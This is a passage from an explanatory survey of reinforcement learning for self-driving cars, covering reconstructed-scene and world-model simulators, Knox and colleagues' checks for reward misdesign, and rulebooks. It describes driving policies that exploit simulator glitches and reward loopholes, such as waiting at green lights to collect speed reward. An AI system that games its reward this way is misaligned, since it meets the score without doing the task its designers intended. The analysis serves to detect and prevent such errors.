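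The policy first learned by imitation. It then drove in the reconstructed scenes, choosing a steering command and a speed command for each half second, while PPO updated it. The reward function penalized hitting a moving object, hitting a static one, moving too far from the human driver's path and pointing too far from the direction of that path. Any of these events also ended the drive, because the renderer usually produces noisy images afterwards.

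Between the PPO updates, the team inserted further imitation steps on real recordings. The mix mattered:

| PPO steps per imitation step | Drives with a collision | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 0.24 m |
| 2 to 1 | 13.7% | 0.27 m |
| 4 to 1 | 8.9% | 0.26 m |
| 8 to 1 | 12.5% | 0.32 m |
| PPO only | 14.3% | 0.35 m |

On 337 test scenes, the policy trained with the best mix collided about 30 times and the one trained by imitation alone about 77 times, a difference too large to be chance. The 4-to-1 and 8-to-1 mixes differ by only about 12 collisions, so it is less certain which ratio is best.

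The paper's headline claim of a threefold reduction in collisions compares RAD with three published imitation planners, which collided in 27 to 34 percent of the scenes. Those planners had never driven in reconstructed scenes before, while RAD had trained in thousands, so part of its advantage may come from familiarity with the renderer. All of these results come from simulation.

The policy may also have learned to speed up needlessly because of the replayed traffic. When a replayed car hit the ego vehicle from behind, an extra training term made acceleration more likely. Gao, Chen and colleagues list the replayed traffic as a limitation, along with poor rendering of pedestrians, unrecorded views and low light.

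### AlpaSim and AlpaGym

AlpaSim is NVIDIA's open-source simulator for camera-based policies. Separate programs handle the images, traffic, physics and vehicle control, so a developer can replace one without changing the others. By default, NuRec supplies the images. In 2026 the company added AlpaGym, which connects AlpaSim to a reinforcement learning program. The example reward in NVIDIA's tutorial is

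progress − 10 · (collision) − 5 · (leaving the road) − 0.01 · (distance from the recorded path).

The learning algorithm, GRPO, runs a group of drives and makes the actions from the better-scoring ones more likely, so it needs no value network. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also announced a learned traffic model that reacts to the ego vehicle. Neither the announcement nor the tutorial gives driving scores before and after training with AlpaGym. NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* page describes the software as in early development, with support for one policy, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5.

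Other teams have published measurements from AlpaSim, though for methods closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPTED* that reinforcement learning on rendered images takes too much computation and risks overfitting to the simulator. They used teacher-student distillation instead. They trained the teacher with PPO on maps and object positions, which need no rendering, and the teacher then corrected a camera-based student as it drove in AlpaSim.

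The scores on 441 unseen scenes were:

| Training | TransFuser | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | 26.5% | 3.9% |
| Further imitation of recordings | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Teacher's corrections in AlpaSim | 41.8% | 37.1% |

VaVAM's score rose more than ninefold, but imitation alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the increase. TransFuser's score also rose, but its rate of at-fault collisions increased from 10 to 23 percent, possibly because drives that used to end early now last long enough to meet other cars. In a separate experiment without images, the method matched reinforcement learning with about a thousandth of the simulator interactions.

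In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot's current policy to AlpaSim. The shipped policy drives real cars every day but scored only 0.377 out of 1 on 433 scenes. It had no route input and could not turn at junctions, and its planned speed tended to decay to a stop in closed-loop simulation. Four published research planners that had never trained in AlpaSim also failed at least half the scenes. A low score in a reconstructed world can therefore reflect unfamiliar images and a different task as well as poor driving.

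Imitation on ordinary recordings, with a route added as input, raised openpilot's score to 0.766. Five rounds of practice in reconstructed scenes, with corrections from a teacher that had an exact map, then raised it to 0.907. The whole process took about 34 hours on one GPU. The score also rose from 0.182 to 0.460 in HUGSIM, another simulator of reconstructed scenes, where the policy had not trained. The gain is therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of AlpaSim, although the two simulators probably share some rendering faults.

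The improvement was almost entirely in steering. The policy caused a front collision in about 15 of the 433 scenes both before and after the practice in AlpaSim. Gao, Liu and colleagues deliberately did not teach it to slow down, partly because replayed cars do not brake for a car that sets off late. When the team sent the policy's planned path directly to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 scenes, because the controller turned the wheels when the brakes could not deliver the requested deceleration. The team did not test the policy on a road.

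### World models

A world model generates the sensor data instead of rendering it from a reconstructed scene. In the notation of the decision process, one network learns both the transition function and the observation model. It produces the next images from a probability distribution

p( next images | recent images, actions, optional controls ).

Most driving world models are video generators. They use diffusion to produce the next short piece of video, consistent with the recent images and the car's movements. The policy receives the new images and chooses its next actions. The model then adds those images to its history, and the cycle repeats.

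Because the model learned from many drives, it can fill in a view that no camera recorded. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model trained on 21,000 hours of driving and compares it with NuRec inside AlpaSim. The two produced similarly realistic video near the recorded path, but farther away NuRec's quality fell sharply while OmniDreams's was much more stable. But the measure of realism compares the statistics of generated and real video, so a pedestrian missing from an otherwise convincing street may barely affect the score.

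World models have several faults of their own:

- **Objects can appear or vanish.** A video generator does not necessarily keep a list of what exists. If a cyclist rides behind a van and the model discards the last images that showed the cyclist, nothing makes the cyclist come out on the other side.
- **Rare actions can have the wrong effect.** In the data for *X-World* (2026), a world model from the carmaker XPeng, the recording car was driving normally 74.8 percent of the time and standing still 21.0 percent. Everything else, including hard acceleration, shares the remaining 4.2 percent. Even small deviations can come out wrong. When Goff and colleagues commanded a sideways move of half a metre, their model showed the car moving less than that.
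- **Errors accumulate.** Each piece of video builds on earlier generated ones. Over a 20-second drive in OmniDreams, the distance from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. Before extra training on long drives, it had risen to 409.2.
- **The policy may have to wait for images.** The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates 0.53 seconds of video at a time. At 50 km/h the car travels 7.4 m before the policy can respond to anything new.

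OmniDreams reduces the first fault by drawing its images over a map with boxes for all road users, whose positions AlpaSim tracks. A reward function can then detect collisions from the boxes. But the image doesn't always match the boxes, so the reward function can penalise the policy for hitting a pedestrian that the image didn't show. A world model without such boxes needs another network to detect collisions in the generated video.

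NVIDIA also ran four policies on 501 scenes in both simulators, and the policies ranked in the same order in each. The company overstates this result when it calls it direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world. Three of the four policies were the same model with different numbers of cameras, the comparison counted only incidents within 4 m of the recorded path, and NVIDIA did not compare either simulator with real drives of these policies.

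### comma.ai's policy on users' cars

Goff and colleagues report road data, which are rare for a policy trained in a world model. Their world model had 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings. They also gave it one second of recorded video from a few seconds later, so that the drive it generated had to end there instead of wandering off. The same network supplied the correct path from each position, and the policy learned to copy that path. This is closed-loop imitation learning, like DAgger, and it uses no reward function.

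They compared three versions of the policy in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator that none of them had trained in:

| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed | Open-loop path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Re-projection | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The version trained only on recordings had the smallest open-loop error but failed most of the driving tests. Closed-loop training improved the results on those tests, and the older re-projection method worked as well as the world model.

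The company then released both simulator-trained versions to users. Over about two months, a group of 500 users made 47,047 trips with the re-projection policy, which was engaged for 48.1 percent of the distance, and 40,026 trips with the world-model policy, which was engaged for 52.5 percent. These figures show that both policies were usable on real roads, which few other results in this field show. They are weak evidence about safety, because drivers also switch such a system off for reasons unrelated to its steering. The paper gives no rate of interventions or crashes. The policies controlled only the steering, and a conventional cruise control set the speed.

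That division of work avoided a serious problem. The world model had to reach the recorded future, so it sometimes turned a traffic light green so that the car could continue. This is harmless for a policy that only steers, but one that also learned to control its speed in such a world might learn that lights turn green when it approaches.

### Waymo, XPeng and Xiaomi

Waymo (2026) announced its World Model in February. Waymo adapted the model from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and it generates camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a text instruction, move other road users or convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. Waymo says the model remains realistic on routes where Gaussian splatting does not.

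The announcement supports these statements with videos but gives no accuracy measurements, comparisons with real drives or results for a policy trained in the model. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that Waymo uses Genie 3 to train its technology on rare cases. Waymo's own post mentions preparing and testing its driver, but not reinforcement learning inside the model.

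XPeng is more explicit about training. According to *X-World*, the company uses the model as an environment for online reinforcement learning, where a policy can practise hard cases such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. The March report shows generated drives of up to 24 seconds from seven cameras, but its results are sample images. It gives no collision rates for a policy before and after such training, and no measured error between commanded and generated movement.

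In November, *X-World 1.6* (2026) added a way to tie the generated video to a real place. The system renders the static parts of a reconstructed scene to guide the world model, while separate controls set the traffic and the ego vehicle's movement. The team prepared about a million training pairs in which the rendering followed a different path from the real video, so the world model had to learn to use the scene's details without copying the rendering's camera movement.

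*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning inside Xiaomi's world model substantially improved a driving policy's collision rate, share of scenarios completed and time to collision. The training and test scenarios both came from NAVSIM recordings, and the tests were also in simulation. Testing on separate scenes can reveal a policy that has memorised its training scenes, but not one that exploits a fault common to every scene the model generates.

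### Keeping the policy where the simulator is accurate

A policy in training can come to exploit these faults, as it can any simulator error. Suppose a pedestrian is blocking the lane in a world model, and the reward is AlpaGym's, with progress running from 0 to 1. Waiting lets the car complete 0.6 of its route. Driving on would complete the route but cost 10 for the collision. If hard acceleration makes the pedestrian vanish with probability p, driving on has an expected reward of

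1 − 10(1 − p),

which exceeds 0.6 when p is above 0.96. A large penalty therefore protects against an occasional glitch. It does not protect against a systematic one, and a neural network tends to make the same error whenever it receives similar input.

The training program can reduce the reward wherever the model seems unreliable, instead of correcting the model. *HaWMPO* (2026) does this for general-purpose robots. A separate network scores how far the generated video has departed from reality, and the learner gives less weight to rewards from video that has departed further. This works only for faults that the separate network can detect.

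Errors have less time to accumulate in short simulated drives, but the policy gets no experience of consequences that appear after the drive ends. In comma.ai's world model, each drive lasted only a few seconds before it reached the recorded future.

Penalizing the policy for leaving the recorded path, or ending the drive when it leaves, as RAD did, keeps the policy where the images are good. But this also prevents some better driving. In one of XPeng's examples, the human driver waited behind a car that turned out to be parked, while the tested policy drove around it. A policy that must stay close to the recording cannot learn to do that.

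Mixing in real recordings, as RAD did, counteracts habits that human drivers do not share, though the policy can still reach faulty parts of the simulator. Freezing the part of the network that processes images, as in *Lao Siji*, probably helps as well, because the policy then has less opportunity to learn the renderer's quirks.

### Choosing a simulator

| | Conventional engine | Reconstruction | World model |
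|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions of road users | Always | As good as the tracking in the recording | Only if the developer supplies them |
| Realistic images | As good as the artists' models | Near the recorded path | Also away from it, but less reliable over time |
| New places and events | Whatever someone builds | Few beyond the recording | Many, without a guarantee of correct physics |

Simulation speed matters as much as realism for reinforcement learning. DriveRL's training, which used object positions instead of images, covered up to about 1,400 hours of driving per GPU-hour. OmniDreams generates 68 frames a second for one camera on a high-end GPU, or 2.3 hours of video per GPU-hour at 30 frames a second. The hardware differs, but the roughly 600-fold gap explains why Da Col and colleagues confined trial and error to a simulator without images, as Xiaomi did with DriveRL.

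Most builders can sensibly divide the work among three kinds of simulator. A conventional simulator can provide the millions of mistakes that reinforcement learning needs, and the exact positions needed to score them. Reconstructed scenes can then train a camera-based student policy to handle realistic images and recover from small errors. A world model is currently most useful for testing the policy on rare events and views far from any recording, because an engineer can replay a failure and discard it if the world model caused it. If the policy also trains in the world model, the builder should test it in a different kind of simulator before it drives on a road.

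## Checking a reward function for errors

A policy trained in an accurate simulator can still learn to drive badly, because training reinforces whatever behaviour the reward function scores highly. A designer can find many errors in the function before training by calculating its score for a few imagined drives.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for errors in reward functions and applies them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. It examines ten of the papers in detail, usually with help from their authors. A reward function that fails any of the four checks on reward shaping, preferences, risk tolerance and loopholes has an error. Failing any of the other four, on missing attributes, redundant attributes, trial-and-error tuning and incomplete descriptions, is only a warning.

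### Why driving rewards are hard to write

A driving reward must combine many attributes into one number. Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside it. Passengers, pedestrians, residents, manufacturers and regulators would weigh these attributes differently, and the right weights also vary between regions.

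Even a single attribute can be hard to define. If the reward for progress is the share of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that sometimes cancels. Legal penalties come as fines, lost time and occasionally prison, which have no common unit. A reward based on collisions omits the fear that late braking can cause passengers even when the car stops safely.

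Much of the outcome is also known only at the end of the drive, when it is hard to tell which actions mattered. Designers therefore often add reward shaping, which is extra reward given as a hint about how to drive.

### A typical weighted sum

Most designers add up several terms, each with its own weight. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a compact example:

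R = β_d · (sₜ − sₜ₋₁) + β_s · v/v_max − β_c · |y|/w + R_end.

The weights β_d, β_s and β_c set how much each term counts. The terms do the following:

- **Progress** pays for the distance covered along the lane since the last step, sₜ − sₜ₋₁, if the car is going the right way.
- **Speed** pays for the current speed v as a share of v_max, which is 80 km/h.
- **Lane position** charges for the sideways distance y from the lane centre, as a share of the lane width w.
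- **R_end** is a bonus for completing the route, or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road.

### Reward shaping

The lane-position term is a typical case of shaping, because staying in the middle of a lane is not the purpose of a trip. Knox and colleagues' rule is that a reward function should measure outcomes, not the way to achieve them. Of the 19 papers they reviewed, 13 clearly used shaping and another two arguably did. Some reward functions penalised changing lanes or steering away from straight ahead, and one penalised having the turn signal on.

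Such hints are usually good advice, but not always. If a car loses 0.1 points per step for each metre it is off centre, then at ten steps a second it loses 4 points by moving over 1 m for four seconds to pass a cyclist, and none by staying centred and passing closely. A lane-change penalty similarly discourages moving away from an erratic driver.

Shaping can speed up learning while lowering the quality of the best policy, so a designer may notice only the benefit. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail used shaping. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping hints from the actual goal, and most didn't compare policies by their return. That makes it hard to tell whether a policy drove badly because it had learned poorly or because it had learned what the reward function rewarded.

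### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that rates how promising each state s is. The program then adds to each step's reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the step, s′ the state after it and γ the discount factor. Over a drive of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

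[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's expected return and doesn't change which policy is best.

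In the cyclist example, let Φ be minus the distance from the lane centre in metres, and let γ be 1. The car loses 1 point when it moves over and regains it when it moves back, however long it stays out.

The rule about final states matters in driving because drives can end in many places. Suppose Φ is minus the remaining distance in metres on a 1 km trip. A successful drive earns 1,000 from shaping. A crash halfway also earns 1,000, with 500 for the distance covered and another 500 at the moment of the crash, when the potential jumps from −500 to zero. Although the second 500 seems to reward crashing, it keeps the shaping neutral and leaves the true reward to penalise the crash. If the designer omits it, the shaping becomes an ordinary progress reward and can change which policy is best.

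Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only form of added reward that cannot make a worse policy score best, whatever the environment. Using any other form safely requires knowing more about the environment. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and training may still fail to find that policy.

### A crash compared with staying parked

People find it hard to score a drive, but they can often agree on which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car stays parked. A sensible person would choose the drive in which the car stays parked.

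Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per metre driven and subtracts 100 points per crash. On a 1 km trip, crashing halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400 and staying parked scores 0, so the function ranks crashing higher.

Knox and colleagues could calculate these scores for nine published functions, and seven of them ranked the crash higher. The table shows five of the nine. Three come from CARLA papers by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, Liang and colleagues (2018), and Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019). The other two come from a paper on crossing junctions by Isele and colleagues (2018) and one on driving through crowds by Cai and colleagues (2019).

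| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Liang and colleagues | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The CARLA reward function gave collision damage a weight of 0.00002. If damage ranges from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues describe it, wrecking the car reduced the reward by as much as losing 0.02 mm of progress.

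The scores depend on assumptions about route length and speed, and leave out discounting. One of the seven failing functions was for a racing game, where safety standards differ. But most of the errors are so large that other reasonable assumptions would not remove them.

### How much risk a penalty allows

A function can rank the parked car above the crash and still allow far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the crash rate at which driving and parking have the same expected score. If p is the share of trips that succeed, this happens when

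p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash) = G(parked),

where G is the return of each drive. Suppose the function pays w per metre and charges C per crash, and the route is L metres long. Parking scores 0, success scores wL, and a crash halfway scores wL/2 − C. Solving the equation gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p / (1 − p) = C/(wL) − ½.

The crashed trip adds another half route, so the distance driven per crash is

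(C/(wL) − ½ + ½) · L = C/w.

The break-even distance is the penalty divided by the reward per metre, whatever the length of the route. With a reward of 1 point per metre and a penalty of 10,000 points, it is 10 km, so a policy that crashes once every 11 km scores higher than one that stays parked.

The two functions that ranked the parked car above the crash had break-even distances of only 0.11 km (Isele and colleagues) and 1.02 km (Cai and colleagues). Knox and colleagues used the full equation to calculate these distances because both functions also penalize time. Their paper gives a crash score of −516 for Cai and colleagues' function, but that score leaves out the car's speed. The 1.02 km follows from the correct score of −2,342.

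Even under the stricter function, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17, who crashes about once every 2,000 km. Knox and colleagues assumed that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would crash about once every 75,000 km. With a reward of 1 point per metre, the crash penalty would have to be 2 million points to set the limit at the drunk driver's crash rate, and 75 million to set it at the sober driver's.

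The human figures come from US data for 2014 and 2015 and include only crashes reported to the police, whereas a simulator can count every light contact. Current crash rates would change the ratio, but hardly enough to close a 2,000-fold gap.

A low penalty does not make crashing the best policy, since a completed trip still earns more. It matters when safety costs progress. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane halfway along the 1 km trip. The car can wait until time runs out and keep its 500 points, or overtake with a probability q of a head-on crash. Overtaking has an expected return of 1,000 − q(500 + C), so it scores higher than waiting whenever q is below 500/(500 + C). The best policy overtakes at the following risks:

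| Crash penalty | Highest risk at which overtaking scores better |
|---|---|
| 100 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% |
| 75 million | 1 in 150,000 |

A penalty for elapsed time further discourages waiting. Chen and colleagues' function subtracted 0.1 for each tenth of a second and 10 for each crash, so ten seconds of waiting reduced the reward as much as a collision. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy may therefore hit an obstacle rather than wait behind it. They also criticise flat penalties, which are the same for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Cai and colleagues used a penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed.

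### The car that will not move

The usual objection to a large crash penalty is that it teaches the car to stay parked. Policies crash often early in training. If a policy crashes every 400 m and earns 1 point per metre, any crash penalty above 400 points makes parking score higher than driving. The policy may then stop moving and never get the practice it needs to drive more safely.

*CaRL* kept its penalty small to avoid this. Completing the route earns 100 points, and a crash subtracts 1 point and ends the drive. A crash halfway therefore scores 49 and parking scores 0, so the function fails the comparison with a parked car. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the points for the rest of the route, and that loss shrinks as the car nears its destination. The total loss is 51 points for a crash halfway but only 6 for a crash with 5 percent of the route left. The policy still drove well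 by the standards of learned planners, so a function that fails the check can be useful in training, but a high return from it is poor evidence of safety.

Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, such as one trained by imitation. Alternatively, the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The break-even rule suggests how fast to raise it. At 1 point per metre, the penalty should stay below the number of metres the policy currently drives per crash. For example, the penalty could be 300 when the policy crashes every 400 m and 30,000 when it crashes every 40 km. Because the small penalty is temporary, it does not change which policy is best under the final reward function.

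Knox and colleagues proposed this schedule but did not test it. One difficulty is that crashes become rare as the policy improves. At one crash per 75,000 km, even GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion km of training would contain only about 21,000 crashes. Each would carry a penalty of 75 million, compared with rewards of about 1 per metre, which would make the training updates very noisy.

### Loopholes and reward hacking

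Reward hacking means collecting high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. An example is a car that drives in circles because the function gives reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away.

*CaRL* describes a less obvious case, in which a policy trained in CARLA with the reward function of an earlier planner, Roach, sometimes learned to wait at green lights until they turned red. The function rewards the car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward there. If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, a car that never moves gets the full speed reward 86 percent of the time. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but the finished policies still approached them unusually slowly.

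To test for a loophole, a designer can calculate the return of a drive that contains the suspicious behaviour, then change only that behaviour and calculate the return again. If the original drive scores higher, the reward function encourages the behaviour. The test also helps to distinguish reward hacking from simulator exploitation. For example, a car that waits at a green light obeys the laws of physics, so a better simulator would not correct its behaviour.

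Designers can also close loopholes before training. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a Waymo score that compares a planned path with paths rated by people. The standard version checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a policy could plan an implausible path between those moments without losing points. The training version checks every second from 1 to 5. The standard version also counts only the best match among up to three rated paths, so a policy could specialise in the easiest one. The training version instead uses an average that gives better-rated paths more weight.

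Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the reward functions they reviewed. They suspect that the designers noticed such loopholes during training and adjusted the functions to remove them.

### Missing and redundant attributes

If a reward function omits an attribute, the policy can sacrifice that attribute without losing reward. For example, a function that rewards progress but has no term for comfort allows violent acceleration and braking.

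Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, measured this effect for the main score of the NAVSIM benchmark, which some developers now use as a reward. The score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. The team constructed 42 pairs of paths that were alike except that one path in each pair went the wrong way for an average of 8.8 m. The average difference in score was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

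Policies trained on this score can get worse at what the score does not measure. Reinforcement learning raised the score of ReCogDrive's smaller model from 0.863 to 0.905, but the model's compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another policy, NoRD, improved on both, though it started from a much lower score and so had more room to improve.

A reward function can also include an attribute but measure it too coarsely. NAVSIM's comfort term is pass or fail, so changes in smoothness within the passing range do not affect the score. Only 0.14 percent of the drives that Zhu and colleagues evaluated failed the comfort test. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive's planned paths rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². The simulated car smoothed out much of this increase, and its own peak rose from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

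Redundant attributes count the same outcome twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of penalizing both collisions and repair costs, which penalizes damage to the car twice. The weighted sum from *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* has a similar overlap between its speed and progress terms. With ten steps a second, a car at 10 m/s covers a metre in one step and receives 0.45β_s from the speed term. At 5 m/s it takes two steps and receives half as much in each, so the total is the same. Without discounting, the speed term therefore rewards distance, which the progress term already rewards.

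### Trial-and-error tuning

Knox and colleagues asked the designers how they had arrived at their reward functions. They received answers for eight papers, and in all eight cases the designers had used trial and error. The designers wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

A tuned reward function may suit only the roads and the training program used to tune it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a reward function that made a simulated car crash on a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars. This road was easy by a common measure of difficulty, so a designer who tested only hard cases would probably have missed the error.

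*CaRL* shows how much the training settings can matter. Its developers compared their own reward function with Roach's at two mini-batch sizes, the number of recorded steps behind each adjustment of the network. The driving scores in CARLA were:

| Reward function | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

A designer who tuned with the smaller size would have rejected the function that produced the best policy. Although Roach's function is full of hints, the policy trained on it with the larger size learned not to drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car scored well on position and direction.

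Knox and colleagues accept trial and error as a way to tune shaping that is separate from the true reward, or to correct the true reward after a policy's behaviour reveals an outcome the designer overlooked.

The last check is whether the designer has written down the whole problem: the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a step and the events that end a drive. Only one of the ten papers did so thoroughly. Without the step length, for example, readers cannot work out whether waiting is penalized more than crashing, because a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 1 point per second at ten steps a second but only 0.2 at two.

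### Practice since 2021

Later reviews find more discussion of these errors but no general change in practice. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most reward functions still summed their terms and that many left out comfort. The only validation framework they found was Knox and colleagues' checks, which they considered hard to apply by hand in complex traffic. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, also describe weighted sums as typical. They defend shaping as effective in practice despite its drawbacks, and call reward design an open problem.

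Delavari and colleagues' review of about 100 CARLA papers lists 38 with reward functions that penalise distance from the lane centre, but only seven with functions that penalise traffic infractions such as running a red light, and four with functions that penalise jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration).

Some recent reward functions cover more of traffic law. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) penalises running red lights, driving against the lane direction, speeding and reversing. Its reward is still a weighted sum, with a small penalty per step to discourage stalling. Distelzweig and colleagues used a sum of nine terms, with weights from 3 for a collision to 0.000025 for each time step. Adding terms leaves fewer gaps in the reward function but gives the designer more weights to tune.

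None of these reviews appears to repeat the crash calculation for newer functions, so it is unclear how many would pass. The example reward in NVIDIA's AlpaGym tutorial gives 1 point for a full route and subtracts 10 per crash. It ranks a parked car above a crash, but its break-even distance is ten routes. For 200 m routes, that is one crash every 2 km, only about twice the distance for the strictest function in the 2021 study.

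Tools for checking reward functions have begun to appear. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of recorded behaviour, such as drives, agrees with an expert's. This extends the comparison of a crash with a parked car to many pairs. The researchers tested the measure with people choosing reward functions for a simple simulated task, not for driving.

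Language models have automated the trial and error of reward design. In the systems compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a model writes several reward functions, a program trains a policy with each, and the model revises the best one. The tests used simulated robots. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple controllers by hand that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The fault therefore lay in the benchmark's reward rather than in the learning method, so faster tuning against the same reward would not have removed it.

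## Writing a reward that covers diverse driving situations

A car should not cross a solid line on an empty road, but it should when a stopped lorry blocks its lane. A reward function with fixed weights needs a single penalty for crossing that suits every situation. Suppose the function gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 20 points for crossing. On an empty road, cutting a bend might save 2 m, which is worth less than the penalty, so the car stays in its lane. If a lorry is parked 40 m before the destination, passing it gains 40 points, so crossing is worth the penalty.

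Now suppose the car is behind a tractor doing 5 m/s, on a road where the car could do 15 m/s, with a minute of the drive left. Overtaking would gain 600 m, but it would mean illegally crossing the solid line. The penalty for crossing would have to be above 600 to keep the car behind the tractor and below 40 to let it pass the lorry, so no single value works for both. A reward function can pass all eight checks for reward errors and still have this problem.

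### Changing the weights with the situation

The most direct remedy is to change the penalty when an exception applies. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no reward function with this kind of adaptation to the driving context. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) presents one for a blocked lane. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but makes an exception when something blocks the lane. The reward function normally applies full penalties for colliding, leaving the lane and leaving the road. When the car approaches an obstacle, it reduces the penalties for leaving the lane and leaving the road to a tenth.

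The team trained policies in CARLA on 800 of 1,000 scenarios, each with an object blocking the lane somewhere along an 80 m route. The new reward had no clear effect on policies that controlled acceleration and turning directly. Results improved when the policy instead chose a sideways offset and a conventional planner drew the path, and adding the new reward to this version improved them further. Most of the remaining failures came from returning to the lane too early.

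The exception is broader than the law because, near an obstacle, it also cuts the penalty for leaving the road to a tenth, although only crossing the line is justified. The reward function also relies on the simulator's exact data to determine when an obstacle is near. To extend this to ordinary traffic, a designer would have to define a blocked lane precisely, so that the exception applies behind a lorry that is unloading but not behind one waiting at a red light.

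### Rulebooks

A rulebook ranks the rules instead of weighting them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed the idea at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule r gives a drive x a number r(x), which is zero if the drive obeys the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if the following holds for every rule r:

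if r(x) > r(y), then some higher-priority rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, a drive may be worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one.

One of their examples solves the lorry problem with three rules, in order of priority: avoid getting stuck behind an obstacle, stay in the lane, and keep the path short. Waiting behind the lorry breaks the first rule, so the car crosses the line. A moving tractor does not block the lane, so the car follows the second rule and stays behind it. This order works at any distance and speed, but only because the designer wrote a rule about blocked lanes. With just "stay in the lane" and "make progress", the car would stay behind the lorry forever if the lane rule came first, and could overtake the tractor if progress came first.

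A car must sometimes break a rule, so each rule includes a measure of how badly it is broken. The speed rule can count the seconds spent above the limit, and the rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to them. In one test, an electric car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when its planner received false data showing that two vehicles had appeared 12 m ahead, one in each lane. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed 12.9 m to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

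nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They argued that regulators, not engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

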